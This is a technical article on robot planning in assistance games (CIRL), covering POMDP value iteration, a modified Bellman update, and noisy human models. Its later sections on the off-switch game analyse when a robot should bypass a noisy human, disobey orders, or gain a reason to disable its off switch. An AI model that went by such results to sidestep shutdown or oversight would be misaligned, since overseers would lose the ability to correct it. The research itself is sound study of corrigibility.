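# Planning for a robot whose human partner is noisy, bounded or still learning

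## How a human's reactions enter a robot's plan

Planning around people is the part of robotics and artificial intelligence concerned with machines whose results depend on what a nearby person does next. A kitchen robot, a self-driving car at a junction and a program that guesses which folder its user is looking for must all predict a person's reaction to choose well. The simplest theory assumes that the person always takes the best available action. Real people make mistakes, look only a few steps ahead and change their behaviour with experience, and each of these alters the calculation the robot has to do. Much of the theory has developed around the assistance game, a cooperative case in which a human and a robot work towards the same result but only the human knows what that result should be.

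### A kitchen with two cooks

A small cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduces most of the concepts needed here. A human and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). The robot does not know which, and the human cannot tell it. This restriction represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. At each step, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of one ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if the meal matches the human's recipe and 0 otherwise.

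The state consists of the ingredients prepared so far and the recipe the human has in mind. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward of taking it now, given what the human and robot will do afterwards. Suppose the human wants a sandwich and adds a slice of bread. Her action has a Q-value of 1 if the robot will then add the second slice, and 0 if it will add a tomato.

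The standard model for planning when a robot can see the food but not the recipe is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to this kind of planning. A POMDP has a set of states, the agent's actions, the observations it can receive, the probabilities that connect these, a reward function, and a discount factor that shrinks rewards more the later they come. Since the agent never sees the whole state, it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and revises that belief after each observation.

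If the human chooses her ingredient based only on the food and her recipe, the cooking task becomes an ordinary POMDP with the robot as its single agent. The human is part of the robot's environment, and her behavior varies in a known way. The robot infers her recipe by observing her actions.

### What a plan is worth

The robot cannot judge an action without deciding what it will do next, so planners evaluate conditional plans. A conditional plan $\sigma = (a, v)$ consists of an action $a$ to take now and a mapping $v$ that assigns a further plan to each observation. In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, the robot prepares meat now. If the human then prepares bread, the robot prepares more bread; if she prepares tomatoes, it prepares more tomatoes; if she prepares meat, it prepares nothing.

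The alpha-vector of a plan lists its expected value in each possible state:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_{z} P(s', z \mid s, a)\, \alpha_{v(z)}(s')$$

Here $R(s)$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $s'$ the next state and $z$ the observation, which in the kitchen is the human's action. The robot does not know the state, so it weights the entries by its belief $b$:

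$$V_\sigma(b) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, \alpha_\sigma(s)$$

For example, suppose the task has two steps. In each step, the robot moves first and the human sees its move before making hers. Malik and colleagues used this turn order in a pilot study with twelve people. Two steps allow four additions. Soup needs all four, while a sandwich needs three and leaves one turn idle. The robot starts by adding meat, which both recipes require. The human adds an ingredient her recipe still lacks, choosing at random if it lacks two kinds.

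Under a matching plan, the robot adds meat and then copies the human's choice of bread or tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she adds bread and the robot completes it with a second slice. If she wants soup, half the time she adds tomatoes, the robot adds more, and she finishes with bread. The other half of the time she starts with bread, and the robot's second slice ruins the soup. With the sandwich entry first and no discounting, this plan's alpha-vector is (1, 0.5). Under a tomato plan, the robot adds meat and then tomatoes whatever she does, which ruins every sandwich and completes every soup, so the alpha-vector is (0, 1).

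If the robot assigns probability $p$ to the sandwich, the matching plan is worth $p + 0.5(1-p)$ and the tomato plan is worth $1-p$. The matching plan is better whenever $p$ exceeds one third. At even odds, the matching plan is worth 0.75 and the tomato plan is worth 0.5. Value iteration, the classic exact algorithm, makes this kind of comparison for whole families of plans. It works backwards from the last step and selects the plan with the highest value at the robot's initial belief.

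### The assistance game

The calculation above assumed that the human never considered what the robot was going to do. The field began with the same assumption. The 2007 conference paper *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, described a helper's task as an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the person's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) introduced the name hidden-goal MDP for this class of problems. In a longer article with the same title as the 2007 paper, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) include the person's policy in the definition of the problem, along with the states and rewards, and assume that the person is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant".

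Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the person into a second player. Their title is the other common name for the assistance game, usually shortened to CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of watching someone act and inferring what reward she is pursuing, on the assumption that she acts as an expert working alone. The cooperative version drops that assumption. Formally, an assistance game consists of:

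- a set $S$ of world states, which both players observe (the food prepared so far);
- a set of actions for the human, $A^H$, and one for the robot, $A^R$;
- a transition distribution $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ over the next world state;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters (the recipes), where only the human observes the true one, $\theta$, which never changes during play;
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the same for both players;
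- a distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over starting states and parameters, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

The human's policy $\pi^H$ may depend on $\theta$ and on everything that has happened so far. The robot's policy $\pi^R$ may depend only on what has happened. Both aim at the same quantity, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

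An optimal solution is a pair of policies that makes $J$ as large as possible. A best response is a weaker notion, a policy that makes $J$ as large as possible for one given policy of the other player. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) train an assistant that helps with building in the video game Minecraft as a best response to a fixed model of the human player.

A robot can share its owner's reward without copying it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns how much its owner wants morning coffee. It should fetch her a cup, not start wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human and the robot both observe the full state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons and colleagues, 2024) points out that most analysis makes the same assumption. It is harmless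 in the kitchen example, where both can see the bread on the counter.

### Why the calculation goes in a circle

Now suppose the human in the matching plan has some foresight. She wants soup, the robot has added meat, and she knows it will copy whatever she adds next. Bread now has a Q-value of 0 for her and tomatoes have a Q-value of 1, so she always adds tomatoes. This raises the plan's alpha-vector from (1, 0.5) to (1, 1). If the robot were following the tomato plan instead, bread and tomatoes would both have a Q-value of 1, and she would have no reason to prefer either. Her best action therefore depends on what the robot will do next, even when the recipe and the robot's action so far are the same.

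The robot's plan depends in turn on how it interprets her move. Suppose it initially thinks she is equally likely to want a sandwich or soup, then sees her add bread. If she picks at random among missing ingredients, she would add bread with probability 1 if she wanted a sandwich and one half if she wanted soup, so the robot's belief in the sandwich rises to two thirds. If she has foresight and the robot follows the matching plan, she would never add bread if she wanted soup, so the belief rises to 1. The change in the robot's belief therefore depends on her entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else, as well as on the action it observes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe this as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

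The human's policy depends on the robot's plan, the plan depends on the robot's beliefs, and those beliefs depend on her policy. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes what happens if each side just reasons about the other. The robot needs a belief about her goal, she needs a belief about that belief, the robot needs a belief about hers, and so on without end.

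The robot can choose badly if it breaks the circle by assuming that she acts like an expert working alone, as a toy example in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and before she moves the robot considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose the true value is 0.49. An expert working alone makes two staples. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is below one half, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes ninety staples. Together, the 92 staples are worth 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9.

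If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own move. A robot that expects an expert infers that she values the two equally and makes fifty of each, for a total of 51. By the same arithmetic, one of each is her best choice for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert would choose it only at exactly 0.5. Her best response to a robot that expects an expert is therefore to depart from expert behaviour, so the robot's expectation is wrong.

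In this example, even after the robot allows for her new behaviour, it still makes fifty of each when it sees one of each, so she has no reason to change again. This is partly luck. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a single round of mutual adjustment does not generally produce an optimal pair of policies, though they identify a class of games in which it does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the endless regress by letting an imaginary coordinator choose both policies in advance, which turns the game back into a POMDP. As Fisac and colleagues observe, this assumes that both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly before the start. Real people have made no such agreement with their robots, and there may be several possible agreements. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human has a red and a blue button, and a robot can fetch a red or a blue object. The obvious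 convention is to press the red button for the red object, but pressing it for the blue object earns the same reward if both sides expect it.

### Four kinds of responder

How much of this difficulty the robot faces depends on what the human's choice responds to. The easiest case is a human with a fixed policy who ignores the robot's plans. Think of a cook who makes soup in the order printed on the packet. She may well react to what the robot has already added, because the food is part of the state. What she does not react to is anything the robot merely intends. She can be part of the environment, and the robot's model of one step is

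$$P(s', a^H \mid s, a^R) = T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \pi^H(a^H \mid s, a^R)$$

where $s$ now includes the recipe. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with the general result that finding the best response to any fixed human policy amounts to solving a single-agent POMDP. The policy does not have to be a good one. In the 2014 model of Fern and colleagues it "need not be optimal in any sense".

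The assumption that the human follows a fixed policy is a simplification, but it can still be useful. Fern and colleagues tested their assistants on twelve computer science students. In a kitchen game with eight recipes, the assistants cut the number of actions the students had to take by 54 or 64 percent, depending on the planning shortcut. In a second game, where the assistant opened doors on the way to a goal, some students kept to a fixed path whatever it did. Others were more flexible, so a fixed policy only approximates their behavior.

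The opposite case is the perfect maximiser, such as the soup cook who knows the matching plan and therefore never opens with bread. She cannot go into the environment in the ordinary way, because the environment would then change whenever the robot considered a different plan. In Malik and colleagues' notation her Q-value carries the robot's whole conditional plan $\sigma = (a^R, v)$ as an argument:

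$$Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

The human's reaction enters through the term $v(a^H)$, which is what the robot will do next if she does $a^H$. The coordinator's reduction accounts for her by searching over decision rules, each of which assigns a human action to every possible recipe. Malik and colleagues instead use a modified Bellman update, which computes her reaction from the Q-values while building the plan.

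A noisy or bounded chooser falls between these two cases, and whether the robot can treat her as part of the environment depends on where her errors come from. Suppose a soup cook usually picks the better ingredient but sometimes slips, more often when the mistake matters less. She is usually modelled as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. She rarely opens with bread if the robot follows the matching plan, because bread would ruin the soup, but she opens with bread as often as with tomatoes if it follows the tomato plan, because she loses no value by doing so. Her error rate depends on the robot's plan, so the robot can't treat her as part of the environment, for the same reason that it can't treat the perfect maximiser that way.

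Another bounded cook considers only the food in front of her and values every missing ingredient equally. She is the human from the first calculation, and the robot can easily model her as part of the environment. Limits on memory can be handled similarly. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats helping a person with biased beliefs as an assistive POMDP, in which the AI can suggest an action or remind the person of something she observed earlier. Standard planning methods often perform poorly on belief spaces this large.

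The last case is a human who is still learning. On Monday she wants soup, starts with bread, and watches the robot ruin the soup by adding a second slice. On Tuesday she starts with tomatoes. Her policy has changed, so a robot that treats it as fixed will misread her. If her choice on Tuesday depends only on what she has seen, and the robot knows the rule by which she learns, the robot can again treat her as part of the environment by adding her memory to the state, though this can make the state much larger. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, an essay on LessWrong, recalls that in CIRL the only hidden quantity was the human's reward parameter. With a human who was still learning, the essay says, the robot also had to track a belief state built from everything she had observed, and even computing the robot's optimal policy was hard. She observes the robot's actions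 too, so its plan affects how she will behave later. If she also looks ahead to the robot's future moves while she learns, enlarging the state is no longer enough, because her choices and the robot's plan again depend on each other.

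## Exact planning when the human always picks the best action

The coordinator that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016 makes exact planning possible when the human always takes her best action, but the resulting POMDP has an enormous number of actions. Two years later, Malik and colleagues removed most of those actions without losing the optimal solution. Their method works well even when the human could have many different goals, but planning is still difficult when she has many actions to choose from.

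### The coordinator's instructions

The assistance game is a kind of decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, a problem in which a team works towards a shared reward but each member sees different things and cannot tell the others about them. Exact algorithms for the general case take doubly exponential time (an exponential of an exponential), so they are practical only for tiny problems. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis showed how to recast a broad class of team problems as a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

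This decision-maker is the coordinator, which knows only what all the players know. In the kitchen, it knows the food but not the recipe. The coordinator therefore gives the human a decision rule, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup", and the human follows the part that applies to her. The robot has no private information, so the coordinator picks an action for it.

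Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games suit this approach unusually well. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator must track everything each player may have privately observed, and the possibilities multiply at every step. In an assistance game, the human's only private information is $\theta$, which she learns at the start and which never changes. The POMDP therefore has just $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each combination of food and recipe. It also follows that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state of the world, the robot's belief and, for the human, $\theta$.

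The difficulty lies in the actions. Each of the coordinator's actions combines a robot action with a decision rule, so their number is

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$$

With three ingredients, each player has four actions, including doing nothing. Two recipes allow 4² = 16 decision rules, which makes 64 joint actions when multiplied by the robot's four actions. Six recipes allow 4,096 decision rules and 16,384 joint actions. Many of the rules are absurd, such as one that has the human add tomatoes if she wants a sandwich, which ruins it. A standard POMDP algorithm still evaluates every rule with every robot action and everything that might follow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem could still be very hard to solve because of its larger action space.

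### Replacing the search with a maximum

Malik and colleagues noticed that the planner already has the information it needs to work out which rule the human will follow. Write the state as $s = (x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the food prepared so far. Suppose the robot is considering a conditional plan $\sigma = (a^R, v)$, and the coordinator pairs it with a decision rule $\delta$. The alpha-vector of this pair is

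$$\alpha_{\sigma,\delta}(x,\theta) = R(x,\theta) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T(x' \mid x, \delta(\theta), a^R)\; \alpha_{v(\delta(\theta))}(x',\theta)$$

This is the ordinary alpha-vector formula, except that the decision rule supplies the human's action. The sum runs only over food states because the recipe can't change.

Value iteration works backwards, so by the time it evaluates $\sigma$ it has already computed the alpha-vectors of all the later plans that $\sigma$ might use. The mapping $v$ specifies which of these plans the robot will follow after each human action. The sum in the formula is therefore the human's Q-value for the action $\delta(\theta)$, and the planner can calculate the Q-value of any other action she might take in the same way. It can do this without knowing her recipe, because an alpha-vector has an entry for every recipe, and without a separate reward function for her, because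 she and the robot receive the same reward.

The entry for soup depends only on what the rule prescribes for soup, and the entry for a sandwich only on what it prescribes for a sandwich. The planner can therefore pick the best action for each recipe separately:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q_H(x,\theta,\delta(\theta),\sigma) \;=\; \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, \max_{a^H} Q_H(x,\theta,a^H,\sigma)$$

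The left side compares whole decision rules, and the right side compares actions for one recipe at a time. With four actions and six recipes, the right side requires 24 Q-values, while the left side requires comparing 4,096 rules. The exchange is valid only because the human knows $\theta$. If she were unsure whether she wanted a sandwich or soup, she would have to take the same action in both cases, but the right side would let her choose a different action for each, as if she knew which she wanted.

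The belief $b$ has no influence on which action is best for a given recipe, so the planner can ignore it until the end. This leaves the modified Bellman update (a Bellman update computes what a plan is worth from the values of whatever comes after it):

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

This also removes the circular dependence between her policy and the robot's plan. The planner works out her reaction to each candidate plan separately, after that plan has fixed all of the robot's later responses. Once the robot has chosen a plan, it uses the same reactions to interpret what she does, ruling out every recipe for which she would have acted differently.

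### One update by hand

The two-step kitchen game from earlier is small enough to solve on paper. A sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, and soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two tomatoes.

The planner starts with the last step, where the robot has four possible plans: add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. For each plan, it checks whether the human can finish her meal with one more addition. Suppose only meat is on the counter and the robot's last action is to add bread. The plan's entry for a sandwich is 1, because she can add the second slice. Its entry for soup is 0, because the pot still lacks two tomatoes and she can add only one.

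Now the planner moves back to the first step and considers a candidate plan. The robot adds meat. If the human then does nothing, it adds bread. If she adds either bread or tomatoes, it adds tomatoes. If she adds more meat, it does nothing. Her Q-values follow from the last-step entries:

| Her first action | Robot's next action | Q-value if she wants a sandwich | Q-value if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|
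| Bread | Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Bread | 1 | 0 |

The highest value in each of the last two columns is 1, so the plan's alpha-vector is (1, 1), which means the pair succeeds whichever meal she wants.

The coordinator's method would combine this candidate with all 16 decision rules. Two of the resulting vectors are (1, 1), two are (1, 0), six are (0, 1) and six are (0, 0). The modified update computes (1, 1) directly, which is at least as good as the others for both recipes.

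Under this plan, a human who wants a sandwich has to wait on her first turn, because the robot would respond to bread by adding tomatoes. A cook working alone would have no reason to wait. In the solution Malik and colleagues computed for these two recipes, the human also adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. The plan would work poorly with a cook who adds whatever her recipe lacks. If she wanted a sandwich, she would add bread and the robot would ruin it, so for her the alpha-vector is (0, 1).

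The matching plan, in which the robot copies the human's choice, is also optimal, but she needs to know which plan the robot is following. If she expects it to copy her but it is waiting for her to stand idle, she adds bread for a sandwich and the robot adds tomatoes. If the two recipes are equally likely, the pair then succeeds only half the time, even though each is following their part of an optimal plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to future work.

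### Why the result is still optimal

Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with the modified update computes an optimal policy for any assistance game (Theorem 1). They also prove that the modification reduces the time and memory needed for each step of value iteration by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ (Theorem 2).

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the human being able to compute her Q-values exactly. She can do so because she knows the current state and the alpha-vectors contain the value of the robot's plan in every state. Taking the maximum Q-value keeps her best action at every step, so the planner discards only actions she would never take. The best remaining policy is therefore the best overall.

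That argument covers her actions, but the algorithm also discards whole robot plans after each step to keep the list from growing out of control. This is less obviously safe. A planner can drop a plan if, at every belief, some other plan is worth at least as much. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) explain in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* that this is harmless in an ordinary POMDP. The replacement can differ from belief to belief, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) also points out. Suppose three plans have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Neither of the first two beats the third for both recipes, but at any belief one of them is worth at least 0.5, so the planner never needs the third.

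In an assistance game, replacing a later plan changes the human's Q-values, and so may change what she does now. The planner might therefore seem to risk discarding a plan that looks useless but that it needs because of how the human would have reacted to it.

If the human always picks the best action, discarding these plans can't make the robot worse off. Suppose a larger plan relies on a discarded plan at some later point, and the human's decision rule is held fixed. Whatever belief the robot starts from, after each of her actions some kept plan is worth at least as much as the discarded one at the robot's new belief. Substituting that kept plan can't lower the total value, because her behaviour hasn't changed. When she is then allowed to react to the new plan, she switches only if switching earns more. The robot shares her reward, so the value can't fall at this stage either.

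Only the second stage requires the human to be a perfect maximiser. A human who chooses with noise can do worse after one of her options improves, because she may pick it more often instead of a better one.

### Partners who know more

The modified update relies on the human knowing $\theta$ and everything the robot knows. Later work has shown that having one player know everything the other knows is useful well outside the assistance game.

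Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet (2020), in *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing*, studied pairs in which one partner knows everything the other sees and does, but neither sees the full state of the world. The better-informed partner can act optimally on her belief about the state, while the other has to hold a belief about that belief. If the better-informed partner sees the full state, her belief reduces to a single state and the problem becomes the one Malik and colleagues solved.

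Xie and colleagues also found an efficient update for the more general problem, but only by limiting the stored values to situations that arise under the best joint policy found so far. Keeping a value function for all situations still took too much computation. On one small benchmark, the limited method was 5 times as fast as one variant that kept the full function and 200 times as fast as another.

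Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, extended the idea to larger teams in which each player knows everything its subordinate knows. Their example is a line of self-driving vehicles, each passing all its data to the vehicle behind. Choosing everyone's decision rules together takes doubly exponential time. Their planner instead chooses an action for the player at the bottom of the hierarchy, then one for the next player up for each thing that player might know, and so on to the top. They prove that choosing in this order does not make the plan worse. In the kitchen, the robot is at the bottom and the human is at the top, so the two-player version chooses the robot's action first and then the human's best reply for each recipe.

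### How much time the update saves

Malik and colleagues timed both versions of exact value iteration on cooking problems with two ingredients, so that each player had three actions.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

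With three recipes instead of two, the standard method took almost 90 times as long, while the modified method took about 50% longer. The computer had 16 gigabytes of memory.

The measured speedups are larger than the factor in Theorem 2. With three actions, the theorem gives a factor of 9 for two recipes and 27 for three, but the modified version ran about 60 and 3,500 times as fast. This is probably because the theorem describes a single step. Any surplus plans that remain after one step are used to build plans for the next, so the surplus compounds. In the two-step kitchen with three ingredients, the robot has 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 conditional plans from an empty counter. If every step also includes a decision rule, the count is 64 × 64⁴, or just over a billion.

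The standard method in this comparison was plain value iteration, which lists every decision rule. Some exact methods for Dec-POMDPs avoid part of that work, for instance by using an integer-programming solver to choose the rules, and might have narrowed the gap. However, Xie and colleagues report that such methods still scale poorly, and these methods don't exploit the fact that one partner knows more than the other.

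### What remains exponential

The modified update removes the decision rules, but the robot's own plans are still numerous. The planner can combine the robot's responses to the different human actions in any way. If $\Gamma$ is the set of plans kept from the later step, the number of new plans is

$$|A^R| \times |\Gamma|^{|A^H|}$$

This is the usual formula for exact POMDP planning, as Pineau and colleagues give it, with the human's actions as the observations. Suppose the robot and the human each have three actions and the planner discards no plans. With one step left, there are 3 plans. With two steps left there are 3 × 3³ = 81, and with three there are 3 × 81³, or about 1.6 million. With four there are about 10¹⁹.

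Much of this list is redundant. In the plan worked out by hand above, the human never starts by adding meat, because a second unit of meat ruins both recipes. The planner still generates four versions of that plan that differ only in how the robot would respond if she did. All four have the vector (1, 1), so the planner needs only one. Any plan with this vector also makes the other 1,023 plans for the empty counter unnecessary, because no plan can earn more than 1 for either recipe.

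Discarding plans is therefore essential, but it also takes computation. To test each plan, the planner solves a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) with one variable for each state and one constraint for each competing plan. It also has to generate the plans before it can test them. Pineau and colleagues note that, with good pruning, the number of plans often seems to grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the worst case, the growth is doubly exponential.

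The number of recipes now matters much less. Adding a recipe lengthens each alpha-vector and may mean that more plans are worth keeping, but it no longer multiplies the number of actions. Adding an ingredient matters far more because it gives the human another action, which raises the exponent. If the human and robot each have four actions instead of three, the number of plans before pruning is 4 with one step left, 1,024 with two and about 4.4 trillion with three.

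In the experiments, too, both versions of value iteration slowed down much more with extra ingredients than with extra recipes. With three ingredients, the standard version did not finish within two hours. The modified version took five seconds, still many times longer than it needed for six recipes and two ingredients. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider the remaining computation intractable for a robot that must plan while it operates, so larger problems call for approximate solvers, many of which can use the same update.

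## Exact planning when the human chooses with noise

A person sometimes picks the worse of two actions even when she knows what she wants, so her robot has to weigh her knowledge against her error rate. The simplest example is a game in which the person and the robot each make one decision.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action whose value only the human knows. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot and the human both receive the action's value if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't.

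Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.6 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.8, because she allows every good action and stops every bad one. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.8(1-e) - 0.2e = 0.8 - e$$

so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below 0.2.

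*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives the value of waiting for any belief and any error rates, which can differ between good and bad actions. In this example good actions are four times as common as bad ones, so at equal error rates wrong vetoes do more damage than missed ones. If the human vetoes 30 percent of good actions and stops every bad one, waiting is worth 0.56 and the robot should act. If she vetoes 5 percent of good actions and lets half of the bad ones through, waiting is worth 0.66 and the robot should ask her.

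The usual model of noise ties the error rate to what is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational human chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(a'))}$$

Each extra unit of value multiplies an action's odds by $\exp(\beta)$. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches the perfect maximiser. In the example her two options always differ by 1, so $e = 1/(1+\exp(\beta))$. This is below 0.2 when $\exp(\beta)$ exceeds 4, so waiting pays only if $\beta$ is above ln 4, or about 1.39. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse quantity, so their perfect human has a $\beta$ of 0.)

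The human's error rate depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value between her options. In this example, a human with $\beta = 1$ errs 27 percent of the time, and the robot should act without her. If the action were worth +3 or −3 instead, she would err less than 5 percent of the time with the same $\beta$. Waiting would then be worth 2.26 and acting 1.8, so the robot should consult her.

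### Noise and the robot's own uncertainty

The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's error rate. If the robot were certain that the action was worth +1, acting would earn 1 and waiting would earn $1-e$, so any noise would be a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty should wait only for a perfect human. They also prove that waiting for a perfect human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. At the opposite extreme, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not.

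For cases in between, they assume that the robot's belief about the action's value $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$, and let $C$ be the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

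The first term is the robot's benefit from the human being more likely to allow better actions. The second is what the robot would lose if she overrode it at random. If her choice had no connection with $U$, the slope $\pi'$ would be zero and waiting would never help, so a robot that treats her overrides as random has no reason to wait for her. In the numerical example, a switch that went off at random with probability $q$ would reduce the value of waiting to $0.6(1-q)$.

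Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot achieves the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A designer could make it wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this reduces value, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach similar conclusions for a robot that learns its beliefs about a person's preferences from a list of her past choices. The person adds independent, normally distributed noise to the value of each option and picks the option with the higher total. They prove that a robot without uncertainty should never defer to such a person. In the example above, the robot would do better to wait for her if the noise had a standard deviation below about 0.84.

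They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, using any of three methods, did defer and made similar decisions. If asking her carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of her preferences should not defer even if she never makes mistakes, because it has nothing to learn from her answer.

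When the human gives many orders, the robot can use the earlier ones to judge the latest. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a series of independent decisions in which the human orders an action and the robot chooses whether to obey. They prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. The noisier the human is, the more the robot can gain in the long run by disobeying, but the gain takes longer to arrive because the robot learns less from her orders about what she wants.

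A robot may also have the wrong value of $\beta$. Milli and colleagues find that this changes how the theoretically optimal robot behaves, but not how a simpler robot behaves when it acts on the reward parameters that best fit the orders so far. In their model, a wrong $\beta$ only scales those estimates up or down, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

Other parts of the model can fail too. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives cases in which a programming error in the reward function removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if the robot and the human see different parts of the situation, the robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

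### An average in place of the maximum

In a longer task the human can slip at every step, and each slip changes what the robot should do next. Malik and colleagues handle this with a generalised version of their modified Bellman update. It replaces the value of her best action with an average over everything she might do:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H(s,\cdot,\sigma)\big)\; Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)$$

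As before, $Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)$ is the human's Q-value for $a^H$ when the robot follows plan $\sigma$. The new term $\pi_H$ is the probability that she chooses $a^H$.

The only condition is that her choice probabilities are a function of her Q-values. Boltzmann choice meets this condition, and so does choosing at random a fixed fraction of the time and picking the best action otherwise. A human who always picks the best action is a special case.

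The condition requires the human to predict perfectly even though she chooses with noise. Her Q-values depend on the robot's whole plan, so she has to know how the robot will respond to everything she might do. She also has to foresee her own later mistakes, because the alpha-vectors for later steps already include them.

Averaging the Q-values instead of taking the maximum adds almost no computation. The planner already had to compute every Q-value to find the largest, and averaging them takes about as much work as comparing them. Malik and colleagues give the same time and memory requirements per step for both.

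For example, in the plan worked out earlier for the two-step kitchen game, the robot adds meat, then adds bread if the human waits and tomatoes if she adds bread or tomatoes. With a perfect human, the plan's alpha-vector was (1, 1), where the first entry is for the sandwich. If she is instead Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 5$, she completes the meal on her last turn with probability $\exp(5)/(\exp(5)+3)$, or 0.980, because one of her four actions completes it and the other three ruin it.

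On her first turn, a human who wants a sandwich has one good action, waiting. Its Q-value is 0.980 and the others' are 0, so she waits with probability 0.978. The sandwich entry is 0.978 × 0.980, or 0.959. A human who wants soup has two good first actions, bread and tomatoes, and picks one or the other with probability 0.993. The soup entry is 0.973.

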